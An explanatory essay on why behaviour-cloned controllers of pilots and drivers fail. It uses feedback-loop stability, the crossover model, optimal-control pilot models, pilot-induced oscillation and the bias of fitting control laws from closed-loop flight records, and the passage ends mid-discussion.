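# What cloning human pilots and drivers shows about the failures of imitation learning

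## Feedback control, behaviour cloning and the question the cases answer

Behaviour cloning builds an automatic controller by imitating a skilled person. The person flies, drives or operates a machine while a computer records what they could observe and what they did. A learning program then fits a rule that predicts the action from the observation. Researchers have cloned people balancing poles, flying aircraft and driving cars since the 1960s, and more recently people guiding robot arms and using computers. A persistent weakness of the method is that a program can predict a skilled operator's next action almost perfectly and still lose control within seconds of taking over.

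Predicting a human's actions is a different job from taking control, because a program that only predicts works on situations the human created, and the human was good at staying out of trouble. Once in control, the program has to deal with situations created by its own actions. The cases differ a good deal in what happens to the human's skill when the program takes over. Engineers who measured gunners and pilots had most of the vocabulary for describing this long before anyone trained a neural network to drive.

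### A driver and a car as a feedback loop

A driver on a straight road notices that the car is pointing a few degrees left of the lane, turns the wheel to the right, and straightens it as the error shrinks. Engineers call this a closed loop because the driver's actions change what the driver observes next. A driver who closed their eyes and repeated yesterday's wheel movements from memory would be steering in open loop. The movements might be identical, but they would not respond to what happened to the car, so if a gust of wind pushed the car off course, it would stay off course.

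The thing being controlled, here the car, is called the controlled element, and only its response to control inputs matters for this purpose. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a review for NATO's aerospace research group, treat the heading of a car as a "rate" element because holding the wheel at a fixed angle produces a steady rate of turn, not a fixed heading. Straightening the wheel stops the turn and leaves the car on whatever heading it has reached. Nearly all the simple elements they consider also don't stay put by themselves, so the operator has to keep working. Some are less stable than a car. A stick standing on an open palm falls faster the further it leans, so even a tiny lean grows if the hand does nothing.

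Two numbers are enough to describe the driver in the simplest version of the loop. The gain is how large a correction the driver makes for a given error, and the effective delay is the time between an error appearing and the correction for it taking effect. If e is the heading error, K the gain (with the car's own response to the wheel folded in) and τ the delay, then

de/dt = −K · e(t − τ)

With a gain K of 2 per second, an error of three degrees produces a turn of six degrees per second back towards the lane after the delay. Without the delay, the error would die away smoothly for any positive gain, but the delay makes the driver keep correcting an error that has already gone and swing past the lane to the other side. The loop is stable if these swings shrink and unstable if they grow. A stabilising strategy is whatever in a controller's corrections makes deviations shrink.

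How close the loop is to instability can be worked out by following one steady swing around it. The car's heading lags behind the wheel by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, and the delay adds a further lag that is larger for faster swings. Trouble comes at 180 degrees, where each correction arrives just as the error has reversed and so pushes it further out. The swing to check is the one for which the correction comes back exactly as large as the error. In this loop its frequency is K radians per second, so the delay contributes a lag of Kτ radians. What remains before 180 degrees is the phase margin, the further lag the loop can bear before it oscillates without dying down:

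phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × Kτ

A driver with a gain of 2 and a delay of 0.3 seconds has a margin of about 56 degrees. A driver with a gain of 4 and the same delay corrects errors faster but has a margin of only 21 degrees. If the second driver's delay rises to 0.5 seconds, the margin falls to minus 25 degrees and every swing is larger than the one before. The equation has some basis in real behaviour, since measurements on pilots led to the crossover model, in which pilot and aircraft together behave much like this driver and car.

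### Why accurate prediction is not enough

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. The expert is the person or controller whose behaviour the policy should copy, and a demonstration is a recording of what the expert observed and did. Behaviour cloning trains the policy by supervised learning, adjusting it until its outputs match known answers, which here are the expert's recorded actions. The trained policy is called a clone.

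Suppose a clone copies the brisk driver exactly, but acts 0.2 seconds later. On a recording in which the car sways gently, once every ten seconds, the clone's steering accounts for about 98 per cent of the variation in the driver's, which is excellent by the usual standards of prediction. When the clone drives the car, however, it is the controller with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a negative phase margin. The equation above then gives swings that double in size about every two seconds, so a wobble of one degree passes thirty degrees in roughly ten seconds. Each of these swings takes a little under two seconds from side to side and back. Swings that fast hardly appear in the recording, because the driver damped them before they could build up, so the test on recorded data gave them almost no weight.

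The same timing error would do little harm to a clone of the calmer driver. With a gain of 2 and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the phase margin is still 33 degrees, and the wobble dies away. Whether a copying error fades or grows therefore depends on the feedback loop around it, not just on the error's size.

Supervised learning ordinarily assumes that the examples a program meets in use come from the same source as its training examples, whatever answers it gives. This assumption makes such cases hard to foresee. It is harmless for a program that reads handwritten postcodes, because mistaking a 7 for a 1 does not make the next envelope harder to read. But if a clone steers slightly too far left, it next sees the road from further left, a view the expert may never have recorded, and its next answer is likely to be worse. The clone's success depends on its error in the situations its own steering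 leads to, but training minimises its average error in the expert's situations.

Widrow (1964), in *Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control*, argued that once a pattern represents the state of the system, learning to make control decisions is the same as learning to classify patterns. Gaines and Quarmby (1968), in *The convergence of adaptive pattern classifiers in control systems*, pointed out that it is fairly simple to determine whether an adaptive classifier will settle on a good rule when it only recognises patterns. The question is much harder when the classifier is also the adjustable part of a control system, because it must then identify its environment while acting on it. Their devices learned from feedback on performance rather than from an expert's example, but a clone has the same problem as soon as it takes the controls.

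Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the clone's own actions lead to. Compounding error means that the gap between clone and expert grows over a run, because each error leads to situations where the clone makes more errors. Later work put mathematical bounds on that growth. One obvious defence is to collect recovery data, which are demonstrations that start from a mistake or a disturbance and show how the expert corrects it.

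### Inheriting, amplifying and losing a strategy

A clone *inherits* a strategy when its corrections shrink deviations as the expert's did. It can also inherit faults. If the expert habitually drives half a metre too close to the kerb, a clone that drives too close by about the same distance has inherited the habit, and may still be stable.

A clone *amplifies* small copying errors, or human quirks that did the human no harm, when they grow in the feedback loop. For example, the late-acting clone turns the wheel in the right direction and by the right amount, but so late that it makes matters worse.

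A clone loses the strategy when the demonstrations do not contain it or the training does not recover it. For example, an expert who never drifts does not show how to recover from a drift. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, report that clones made only of situation-action rules can fail entirely in situations outside the range of their training data. They attribute this partly to the clones having no representation of goals, and so no flexible way to choose an action in a new situation. Suc and Bratko, in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, likewise found that controllers learned directly as classifiers from states to actions are often brittle. Instead, they separately learned the path along which the operator steers the system and how the system responds.

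Amplification and loss can both cause a crash, so a crash alone does not show which occurred. Comparing how the expert and the clone respond to the same disturbance helps distinguish them. A clone that corrects in the right direction but too strongly or too late still has some version of the strategy, while one that carries on as though nothing had happened has lost it.

A single clone can also succeed at one part of a task and fail at another. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie describes a computer game in which the player keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right or leaving it alone. The score depends mainly on how often the cart crosses the middle of the track in a set time. A program built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, from many performances by one expert. The resulting clone kept the cart near the middle, as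 the expert did, and balanced the pole more accurately than the expert did. But because it had fewer errors to correct, its movements no longer carried the cart across the middle, and it scored badly. Michie remarks that nobody had told the clone it had any goal besides mimicry.

### Early copies of human controllers

Engineers first described human controllers in equations without intending to replace them. During the Second World War the British electrical engineer Arnold Tustin, whom McRuer and Krendel call the pioneer of such measurements, studied gunners who aimed a power-driven gun by hand. He found that the speed of the gunner's handle could be usefully approximated from the aiming error and its rate of change, after a delay. The gunner's movements were also jerky and apparently haphazard in ways that no such law captured, and Tustin introduced the term "remnant" for the part that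 a linear description leaves out.

The first machines that imitated a controller balanced a pole on a cart, a task that is easy to set up but needs constant correction to keep the pole from falling. P. E. K. Donaldson probably built the first one, using a method for matching one function to another that he published in 1960 as "error decorrelation".

Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith followed in 1964 with the Adaline, an artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and gives one of two outputs depending on whether the total passes a threshold. According to lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, their Adaline received the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole while another controller was operating, and learned to produce the appropriate force. In a later version by Viral Tolat and Widrow, the inputs were pairs of 5-by-11-pixel images taken a tenth of a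 second apart, because a single image shows where the pole is but not which way it is falling. A teacher supplied the direction of the push for each of 4,225 pairs. After 1,000 training cycles the error was 3.4 per cent, and an Adaline with 110 weights, one per pixel, was enough to balance the pole. It did so despite imperfect agreement with the teacher, whereas the case of the late-acting driver showed that even near-perfect agreement does not guarantee control.

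In *Man-Machine Co-operation on a Learning Task*, Chambers and Michie (1969) had a human train their program BOXES, which divided the possible states of a pole and cart into boxes. The program kept a running account of what the human had done in each box, and when it took control it always chose the action this record favoured. Chambers and Michie pointed out that such a copy can perform better than its trainer. People act inconsistently even in the same situation, and one wrong push can drop the pole, but the program applies the majority decision every time, so the human's errors are "averaged out". This works when the person usually chooses the right action, but the program would copy a mistake that the person made every time.

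Michie later called the improvement the clean-up effect. He cites a review by Tanja Urbancic and Ivan Bratko that found it in pole balancing, simulated flight, telephone-line scheduling and the control of a simulated crane. The review also found that the best clones came from a single person's examples, and that the method did not reliably produce a successful clone from a given set of recordings. Even the successful clones tended to perform poorly when the task changed.

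By the end of the 1980s, the expert being imitated was a driver on a real road. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a network at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a modified Chevrolet van from camera images. Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that it could learn from a human driver in under five minutes and then drive on several kinds of road at up to 20 miles per hour. A good driver stays in the lane and so provides almost no examples of returning to it. To create such examples without anyone having to swerve, the training program shifted the camera images so that the van appeared to be off course, and paired each shifted image with the steering that would bring it back.

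Shifted images could not supply every situation missing from the training data. A typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, noted that the network could drive erratically when it later met one. Unlike a drift out of the lane, a passing car does not result from the network's own errors, but the remedy was similar. Pomerleau modelled the appearance of such rare scenes and added them to the training set, and a network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

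## How pilots change their control strategy to suit the aircraft

In a 1930 report for the Aeronautical Research Committee, the British researchers W. Cowley and Sylvia Skan wrote that they thought it almost impossible to analyse a piloted aircraft mathematically. Even if someone worked out the laws by which a pilot gets the best performance from one machine, they warned, nobody could count on the pilot to follow those laws in a different one. The pilot would adopt new methods for the new machine, perhaps without noticing, and had too many possible laws to choose from for a general analysis. McRuer and Krendel, who reprint the warning in their 1974 review, add that the problem is even worse, because much besides the aircraft affects how a pilot flies.

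Cowley and Skan were right that a pilot's control law changes with the aircraft, but later experiments showed that it changes in a regular way that one short equation can describe. This regularity matters for anyone who wants to copy a pilot, because recordings from a single aircraft contain the law the pilot settled on for that aircraft but very little about how the pilot would find a different law for the next one.

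### Keeping a dot on a mark

Much of the evidence comes from a laboratory task that reduces flying to one display and one stick. The display shows a fixed mark and a moving dot, and the person uses the stick to try to keep the dot on the mark. The distance between them is the error, which represents how far the aircraft is from its target course. The target course changes unpredictably. Engineers call this a compensatory display. It shows only the error, so the person cannot tell whether the target course has changed or the aircraft has moved.

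The recordings that McRuer and Krendel present come mostly from one professional instructor pilot who had practised the task a great deal. He held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger, and an analogue computer simulated the aircraft. The experimenters changed how the simulated aircraft responded to the stick between tests, but kept the display and the goal the same.

In the usual shorthand for these responses, s means taking a rate of change, 1/s means integrating (adding up over time), and Kc is the aircraft's gain. If the response is Kc alone, the stick sets the aircraft's angle directly, and centring the stick returns the aircraft to its original angle. If it is Kc/s, the stick sets a rate of turn, as a car's steering wheel does at moderate speed. If it is Kc/s², the stick sets an angular acceleration, as in a spacecraft without damping. Centring the stick then leaves the spacecraft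 turning at whatever rate it has reached, so the pilot has to push the other way to stop it.

The element Kc/(s − 2) is mildly unstable, so any deviation doubles about every 0.35 seconds if the pilot does nothing. Two other elements add a lag of a third of a second between a stick movement and its effect. The table gives the pilot's response in each case, with delays from McRuer and Krendel.

| Controlled element | What the stick sets | What the person does with the error | Delay (seconds) |
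|---|---|---|---|
| Kc | angle | adds it up over time | 0.18 (a different person) |
| Kc/s | rate | multiplies it by a constant | 0.14 |
| Kc/(s(s + 3)) | rate, after a lag | combines it with its rate of change | 0.16 |
| Kc/s² | acceleration | responds to its rate of change | 0.43 |
| Kc/(s − 2) | rate, with a drift that feeds itself | multiplies it by a constant | 0.07 |
| Kc/((s + 3)(s − 1.5)) | rate, with a lag and a self-feeding drift | combines it with its rate of change | 0.20 |

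McRuer and Krendel found these laws by comparing paper traces of the stick movements and the error. For Kc/s, they shifted the stick trace back by 0.14 seconds, and it lay almost exactly over a scaled copy of the error trace. The pilot was pushing in proportion to the error 0.14 seconds earlier. For Kc/s², the two traces looked unrelated until McRuer and Krendel added up the stick movements over time. The sum resembled the error 0.43 seconds earlier, which means that the stick followed the error's rate of change.

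The pilot of the Kc/s² aircraft starts to move the stick the opposite way while the dot is still moving towards the mark, because the aircraft would otherwise overshoot. With the Kc aircraft, the pilot keeps moving the stick further for as long as an error remains.

Pilots respond more slowly when they have to anticipate. The delay for Kc/s² was three times the delay for Kc/s, and even the modest anticipation needed to offset a lag slowed the pilot slightly. The unstable aircraft instead halved the delay, to 0.07 seconds. McRuer and Krendel matched the traces by eye, so the order of the delays is more reliable than their second decimal place. The 0.18 seconds for plain Kc is not comparable with the other delays because the data came from a relatively untrained person who was not a pilot.

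### The crossover model

The pilot's laws look quite different from one another until each is combined with the aircraft it belongs to. The aircraft acts on whatever the pilot puts out, so the response of the two in series is the product of their separate responses. Write Yp for the pilot, Yc for the aircraft, Kp for the pilot's gain and e^(−τs) for a delay of τ seconds. Then the products are:

- For Kc: (Kp·e^(−τs)/s) × Kc = KpKc·e^(−τs)/s
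- For Kc/s: Kp·e^(−τs) × Kc/s = KpKc·e^(−τs)/s
- For Kc/s²: Kp·s·e^(−τs) × Kc/s² = KpKc·e^(−τs)/s

The pilot supplies whatever the aircraft lacks, and the result is always one integration and one delay. This is the crossover model:

Yp·Yc = ωc·e^(−τs)/s

The element with a lag and no drift also fits, because the pilot's anticipation cancels the lag. For the two unstable elements, the s in the denominator becomes s − λ, where λ sets how fast the drift grows. This difference hardly matters for swings much faster than λ.

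The constant ωc is the crossover frequency, in radians per second, at which the correction is as large as the error. Slower swings produce corrections larger than the error, so the aircraft follows the target closely. Feedback has almost no effect on much faster swings. The model describes behaviour around the crossover frequency and is a weaker guide to very slow or very fast movements. McRuer and Krendel nevertheless call the model "the only thread which has any pretensions to general applicability" among the many situations they review.

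If the target holds still, the crossover model is the equation for the driver on a straight road, with ωc in place of the gain K. The phase margin is therefore the same too, given here in radians, with π/2 for 90 degrees:

phase margin = π/2 − ωcτ

The loop is stable as long as ωcτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. McRuer and Krendel also calculate that an error shrinks without overshooting if ωcτ is below about 0.37. Above that value, the aircraft swings past the target before it settles, and the swings last longer as ωcτ approaches the stability limit.

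Pilots have a good reason to accept some swinging, because a higher crossover frequency makes tracking more accurate. For a target that wanders slowly compared with the pilot's corrections, McRuer and Krendel derive a rule of thumb that they call the one-third law:

(typical error ÷ typical movement of the target)² ≈ ⅓ × (ωi ÷ ωc)²

where ωi is the fastest frequency in the target's movement, and "typical" means root-mean-square. If ωi is 1 radian per second, a pilot with a crossover frequency of 2 leaves an error of about 29 per cent of the target's movement. Doubling the crossover frequency to 4 halves the error to about 14 per cent. It also doubles the lag that the delay causes, so the pilot buys accuracy with phase margin.

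The delay limits how accurately the pilot can track the target. With a delay of 0.14 seconds, the loop is stable up to a crossover frequency of about 11 radians per second. With the 0.43 seconds that the pilot needed for Kc/s², the limit falls to about 3.7. The recording for Kc/s² shows an almost regular oscillation that was not in the target's movement. McRuer and Krendel take such oscillations as a sign of a high gain and a small phase margin, so the pilot was still close to instability despite having found the right kind of control law.

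The unstable aircraft leaves the pilot less room for error because the gain has a lower limit as well as an upper one. For Kc/(s − 2), the pilot has to correct the drift faster than it grows, which requires an ωc above 2. The upper limit is about 21 with a delay of 0.07 seconds and about 10 with a delay of 0.14 seconds. If the delay reaches half a second, no constant gain can stabilize the aircraft. A pilot who responded as slowly here as on the Kc/s² aircraft would have had almost no room for error.

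McRuer and Krendel describe the pilot as an active part of the system who makes up for the aircraft's deficiencies, which takes effort and concentration and leaves the pilot less able to cope with the unexpected. With practice, the crossover frequency rises from trial to trial until it levels off for that person and task. Demonstrations from a beginner and an expert may therefore contain the same kind of control law at different gains, and the beginner's will be less accurate.

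### A copy that cannot adapt

If a clone trained on recordings of the Kc/s aircraft learns the pilot's law perfectly, it pushes in proportion to the error 0.14 seconds earlier and flies that aircraft as well as the pilot did. When the pilot's gain and the aircraft's together give a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second, the delay causes a lag of 0.56 radians, or 32 degrees, at that frequency and leaves a phase margin of about 58 degrees.

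Any time the clone's computer takes to process an observation adds to the human delay that the clone has learned from the pilot. An extra quarter of a second uses up the whole stability margin. The total delay is then about 0.39 seconds, and the aircraft swings from side to side and back every 1.6 seconds without settling. Any further delay makes the swings grow. The same calculation applies to slow policies for robot arms.

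The aircraft's response can also change. Control surfaces have more effect at higher speed, so the same stick movement turns the aircraft faster. If the aircraft's gain triples and the clone's gain stays the same, the crossover frequency rises from 4 to 12 radians per second, the delay causes a lag of 96 degrees, and the loop is unstable. A human pilot would cut their own gain to roughly a third, which would restore the original product of pilot gain and aircraft gain.

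Lowering the clone's gain would fix that case, but not the Kc/s² aircraft. If the clone pushes in proportion to the error, that aircraft accelerates towards the target until it arrives and brakes only after passing it. The two integrations produce a lag of 180 degrees, so even with no delay the aircraft would swing back and forth for ever. Any delay makes the swings grow. With a combined gain of 4 per second squared and the 0.14-second delay, each swing takes about 3.2 seconds and the swings double in size roughly every 2.6 seconds. A lower gain slows the growth but never stops it.

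The opposite mismatch causes a less dramatic failure. A clone of the pilot on the Kc/s² aircraft responds to the error's rate of change. On the Kc/s aircraft, it will not correct a dot that sits still in the wrong place, because a constant error's rate of change is zero.

In both cases, the clone has accurately copied the pilot's stabilising strategy but applied it to an aircraft the strategy doesn't suit. On the faster aircraft, the feedback loop amplifies corrections that were the right size on the original aircraft. On the Kc/s² aircraft, the clone lacks the strategy the pilot would have used. Tests on held-out recordings from the original aircraft could not reveal either problem, because the clone predicts those recordings perfectly.

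Adding recordings from several aircraft helps only if the clone can distinguish between the aircraft. If its only input is the present error, the recordings will pair the same input with a different stick movement for each aircraft, and supervised learning will produce a compromise that may suit none of them. The clone could be given the aircraft type as another input. Otherwise it has to infer the type, as a pilot does, from how the aircraft has just responded to the stick.

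### What the linear law leaves out

The traces that McRuer and Krendel laid over one another never matched exactly. The stick movements still differed by small, irregular wiggles, part of what Tustin had named the remnant. Whether a clone should try to reproduce the remnant depends on whether it is a subtle but consistent response, which a more flexible program could learn, or pure noise, which has no pattern to learn.

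In *Identification of Human Response Models in Manual Control Systems*, Taylor and Balakrishnan (1967) separated a pilot's consistent responses from random stick movements by averaging the movements over repeated runs. Consistent responses survive averaging, while random movements largely cancel out. They then compared the power (mean square) of the movements before and after averaging. In the example they analysed, a linear response to the input accounted for 91.7 per cent of the power and random movement for 4.5 per cent. The other 3.8 per cent came from nonlinear responses and everything else.

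Taylor and Balakrishnan got a similar result from a direct test, in which they added a cubic term to their model of the pilot so that it could respond differently to large and small errors. For a large sudden error, the model pilot reacted slightly faster and overshot more. The extra term explained only a few per cent more of the power, so they concluded that the remnant was mostly random.

They warned against generalising from the one example, because a different aircraft or target can change the proportions markedly. Linear models typically explained between 65 and 90 per cent of the power in a four-minute run, so the example's 91.7 per cent is a favourable case. Still, if about half of a small remnant is random, even a perfect deterministic clone must fall a few points short of predicting every stick movement, and that shortfall alone is no reason to think it flies badly. Leaving out the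 noise may even help, just as BOXES could improve on its trainer's inconsistent pushes by taking the majority decision.

The effect of the pilot's noise, or remnant, also depends on the aircraft. McRuer and Krendel point out that when the aircraft's motion is simply proportional to the stick movement (Kc), the noise passes straight through to the motion, while an aircraft that integrates the stick movements smooths it out. The remnant can also bias engineers' estimates of a pilot's control law from flight records.

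### Acting on an estimate

The crossover model describes the result of a pilot's adaptation but gives no procedure for reaching it. In 1970 David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and W. H. Levison, of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, published a model that calculates the pilot's control law for each aircraft. Its central assumption, which Baron later set out in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control*, is that a well-trained and motivated operator performs close to the best that human limitations allow. Researchers who know those limitations and the task can calculate what the operator should do and compare it with what people do.

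The model pilot sees the displayed quantities and how fast they are changing, but the readings are noisy and arrive τ seconds late. The pilot combines them with knowledge of how the aircraft responds and how gusts usually behave, and forms the best estimate of what the aircraft was doing τ seconds ago. The standard method for this step is a Kalman filter, which continually corrects a running prediction with new, imperfect measurements. A predictor then carries the estimate forward to the present, and the pilot acts on the result. Kleinman and Baron (1971), in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*, give the last step as

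τN·du/dt + u = −(ℓ₁x̂₁ + ℓ₂x̂₂ + …) + noise

Here u is the control movement, and x̂₁, x̂₂ and so on are the estimates of the aircraft's present condition, such as its angle and rate of turn. The weights ℓ decide how strongly the pilot responds to each estimate. The small lag τN stops the control from jumping instantly to a new position, and the noise stands for imprecise movement. To find the weights when there is no movement noise, one minimises the long-run average of

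q₁y₁² + q₂y₂² + … + r·u² + g·(du/dt)²

where the y terms are displayed quantities such as the error. The model pilot therefore tries to keep the errors small without large or abrupt control movements. The constants q, r and g set how much each of these matters.

The same calculation produces different weights for an aircraft that responds differently. Baron reports that Kleinman, Baron and Levison tested the model on three basic tracking tasks, assuming nearly the same human limitations each time. The model matched the pilots' measured responses, their remnant and the size of their errors, without separate rules for adjusting the modeled pilot to the aircraft.

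The model also helped with tasks closer to real flying. In *Prediction and Analysis of Human Performance in a VTOL Hover Task*, Baron and Kleinman compared its predictions for hovering aircraft with measurements from an independent experiment. According to Baron's overview, most predictions fell within one standard deviation of the data, again with essentially the same pilot parameters.

In this account, the estimates x̂ depend on everything the pilot has seen so far, so two moments with identical displays can call for different actions. Baron describes a study of landing approaches in which the model had to estimate a steady updraft and correct for it. Suppose a pilot in an updraft and a pilot in still air see identical instrument readings, with the aircraft exactly on the glide path. The pilot in the updraft should be holding the nose down a little. A clone that receives only the current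 readings cannot determine which pilot to imitate.

Taylor and Balakrishnan's measurements also suggest that a pilot's control depends somewhat on the past, even without an elaborate internal model. In their linear description, the stick's response to a brief error peaked after about a quarter of a second, reversed, and faded out after about one second. Giving a clone the last second of observations would capture this, though an updraft may take longer to recognise.

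Past control movements matter too, because the pilot needs to know how much of the aircraft's motion they caused. When Kleinman and Baron's pilot model had a perfect record of its own commands, it could in some cases calculate part of the aircraft's state exactly by adding them up, without using the display. People cannot do that, so Kleinman and Baron added noise to the model's control movements. A clone that receives its own past actions as an input can learn a similar shortcut.

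Researchers disagree about how much the model's success proves. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual Control Cybernetics*, object that optimal control models have too many adjustable parameters for experiments to validate. Baron's best defence is that the parameters describing human limitations barely changed from task to task, which would be surprising if they only served to improve the fit. The constants in the cost function are harder to defend. Baron concedes that people may not be minimising the quantity the theorist chose, and that assuming a perfect internal model causes problems with beginners. Baron also says that nobody intended the model to copy the structure of the human operator. The model's success is good evidence that skilled pilots act as if they keep a running estimate of the situation, but much weaker evidence about how they compute it.

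### When the pilot makes the aircraft oscillate

Human adaptation can also fail. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's attempts to steady the aircraft keep it swinging or make the swings grow. Despite its name, the oscillation comes from the interaction between pilot and aircraft. The aircraft may fly steadily with nobody touching the stick, and the pilot may have no trouble in a different aircraft.

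The crossover model shows in simple form how a pilot-induced oscillation starts. A pilot with a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.14 seconds, flying an aircraft whose flight computers and control surfaces add another 0.2 seconds, has a phase margin of only 12 degrees. The swings still die away, and on a relaxed flight the pilot may not notice anything wrong. Close to the ground, where small errors matter, the pilot reacts to them more strongly, and raising the gain by about 15 per cent uses up the remaining margin. From then on, each correction comes so late that it feeds the next swing, and the pilot may respond to the larger errors by pushing harder still.

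The Space Shuttle programme encountered the problem before any shuttle had flown in space. On 26 October 1977, the test orbiter *Enterprise* glided down to a concrete runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California on the fifth and last free flight of NASA's approach and landing tests. Near touchdown, the orbiter began to oscillate as its commander, the astronaut Fred Haise, worked the controls. It hit the runway, bounced and then landed safely. Delay in the flight control system contributed to the oscillation, as did a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move. The crossover model as described here does not cover the speed limit, because a surface that cannot keep up with the stick adds a lag that grows with the size of the movement.

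NASA later added a filter that reduced the effect of the stick when the pilot moved it rapidly back and forth. In the crossover model, this lowers the loop's gain when a high gain is dangerous. A pilot can do something similar by easing off the controls, though this takes some discipline when the aircraft is hard to control near the ground.

A clone trained on the recording of an oscillating approach could not distinguish the pilot's mistakes from correct actions. If it accurately learned the pilot's gain and delay and flew the same aircraft, it would inherit the fault and reproduce the oscillation. The clone might also fail to learn to ease off, which ended the pilot's oscillation. Easing off appears in the recording for a few seconds at most. It also depends on recognising that one's own corrections caused the last several swings, which a clone cannot do if it responds only to the present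 error.

Leaving such flights out of the training data removes the bad example but doesn't rule out oscillations, because a clone of a calm pilot can still start one if its computer adds enough delay to the control loop.

### Preview, prediction and changing aircraft

The crossover model is simple largely because it describes tracking with a display that shows only the error. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019) point out in *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* that the model is valid only for this kind of tracking. Pilots and drivers usually see both where they are and where they should be, and often where they will need to be next. In their earlier review, Mulder and colleagues complain that the field has modelled an exceptional case of human control and neglected the typical one.

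A pursuit display, which shows the target and the aircraft separately, allows feedforward. The pilot responds directly to the target's movement without waiting for an error to appear. The ideal feedforward reverses the aircraft's response. If the aircraft turns stick movements into a rate of turn, the pilot works out which stick movements will match the target's turn. Mulder and colleagues describe experiments by Frank Drop in which people did roughly this when following predictable ramps. Their effective delay on such targets could fall close to zero, and they tracked better without losing stability, because feedforward does not pass around the feedback loop. But Mulder and colleagues caution that the remnant can make feedforward appear in the analysis where there is none, or hide it where it exists.

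A clone of such a person might do very well on familiar routes. If the target is predictable enough, the clone could make the right movements at the right time while learning little about correcting errors. Like the driver with closed eyes, it would then do well only until something such as a gust of wind pushed it off course.

When people can see the path ahead, they seem to use two points on it. In laboratory experiments summarised in a 2017 review by Mulder and colleagues, people responded mainly to a point between about 0.6 and 2 seconds ahead. They smoothed out the target's movement at that point and steered to reduce the difference between the smoothed target and the aircraft's current position. Some added a quicker, open-loop response to a point between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds ahead, which helped them follow sharp changes in the target. A pilot's reaction delay harms tracking less when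 the pilot can see what is coming, but it still limits how fast the pilot can correct for unexpected changes.

People also change how closely they follow the target. On a pursuit display, they aimed at the target itself with a Kc/s aircraft, but with Kc/s² they tended to aim slightly inside its movements, which helped them avoid overshooting. Mulder and colleagues suspect that skilled operators also respond differently to the same error depending on where it occurs on the screen. For example, a target near the right-hand edge will probably soon move left, so there is little point in chasing it. Nobody had found this behaviour when they wrote in 2019. They attribute this to the usual analysis, which fits one fixed control law to a whole run and so averages out any such variation.

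People respond to forces they feel as well as to what they see. A driver feels forces from the tyres through the steering wheel, and tensed arm muscles resist a sudden pull before the car visibly moves. People can stiffen or relax their arms to suit the task. McRuer and Krendel's recordings of muscle activity show the pilot's opposing muscles pulling against each other even when the pilot applied no net force to the stick. If a clone were trained only on camera images and wheel angles, its training data would include the effect of the driver's response but not the force that triggered it.

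The largest gap concerns the ability that Cowley and Skan described in 1930. The crossover model describes a pilot who has practised on one aircraft and the same pilot after practice on another, but not the transition between them. Mulder and colleagues distinguish the slow learning of a beginner who is becoming skilled at a fixed task from the fast adaptation of an expert whose aircraft suddenly changes. They propose that the expert notices a mismatch between the aircraft's actual and expected responses, and adjusts both the control law and the stiffness of the arm. As of their 2017 review, it was still unknown how quickly this happens or whether people change back as readily. Answering these questions requires experiments in which the aircraft changes mid-run. Training a clone to adapt in the same way would also require recordings of such runs, with enough history in each observation for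 the clone to detect the change.

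## How fitting flight records can recover the aircraft instead of the pilot

A longer history would help a clone recognise a changed aircraft, but it also contains the effects of the pilot's own movements. Each push on the stick moves the aircraft, and the display shows the result a moment later. A record of the error and the stick movements therefore reflects both how the pilot responds to errors and how the aircraft's response to the stick changes them. A program that looks for the best match between the two signals can find either relationship, or a mixture of both.

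Pilot modellers encountered this problem in the 1960s, when they tried to infer pilots' control laws from records of ordinary flight as well as from laboratory tasks. Half a century later, machine-learning researchers found a similar problem in clones that drove badly even though they predicted their experts' actions well.

### Two laws in one record

Let i be the outside signal, such as the movement of the target or a gust, e the displayed error and c the stick movement. As before, Yp is the pilot's response and Yc the aircraft's. The pilot's noise, or remnant, is n. The loop then obeys two equations:

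e = i − Yc·c

c = Yp·e + n

At any one frequency, Yp and Yc are complex numbers, whose size gives the gain and whose angle gives the lead or lag. Multiplying by j, the square root of −1, moves a swing a quarter of a cycle earlier, and dividing by j moves it a quarter of a cycle later. Solving the two equations gives

e = (i − Yc·n) / (1 + Yp·Yc)

c = (Yp·i + n) / (1 + Yp·Yc)

The pilot's noise appears in both lines, because it moves the stick directly and reaches the display by way of the aircraft.

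The naive estimate of the pilot's law is the number that, multiplied by e, comes closest to c in the least-squares sense. If i and n are unrelated, that number is

estimate = (Yp·Φii − Yc*·Φnn) / (Φii + |Yc|²·Φnn)

Here Φii and Φnn are the power of the outside signal and of the pilot's noise at that frequency, |Yc| is the aircraft's gain, and Yc* is the complex conjugate of Yc. The formula is a weighted average of the pilot's law, Yp, with weight Φii, and the negative inverse of the aircraft's law, −1/Yc, with weight |Yc|²·Φnn. The estimate therefore approaches Yp when the outside signal dominates and −1/Yc when the pilot's noise dominates. Frostell (1971) also derived this second limit in *A Comparison of Pilot Describing Function Measurement Techniques*.

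Take an aircraft that turns stick movements into a rate of turn, at a frequency where Yc = 1/(2j). Suppose the pilot simply multiplies the error by 4, the outside signal has a power of 1 and the pilot's noise a power of 4. Then |Yc|² is ¼, the two weights are equal, and the estimate lies halfway between 4 and −2j:

estimate = (4 − 2j) / 2 = 2 − j

The estimated pilot has a gain of about 2.2 instead of 4 and a lag of 27 degrees that the real pilot does not have. This wrong law fits the data better than the true one, so a program that picks the law with the smallest average error will choose it. In this example, the stick movement has a power of 4. The true law leaves an unexplained remainder with the same power, while the wrong law leaves one with a power of only 2.

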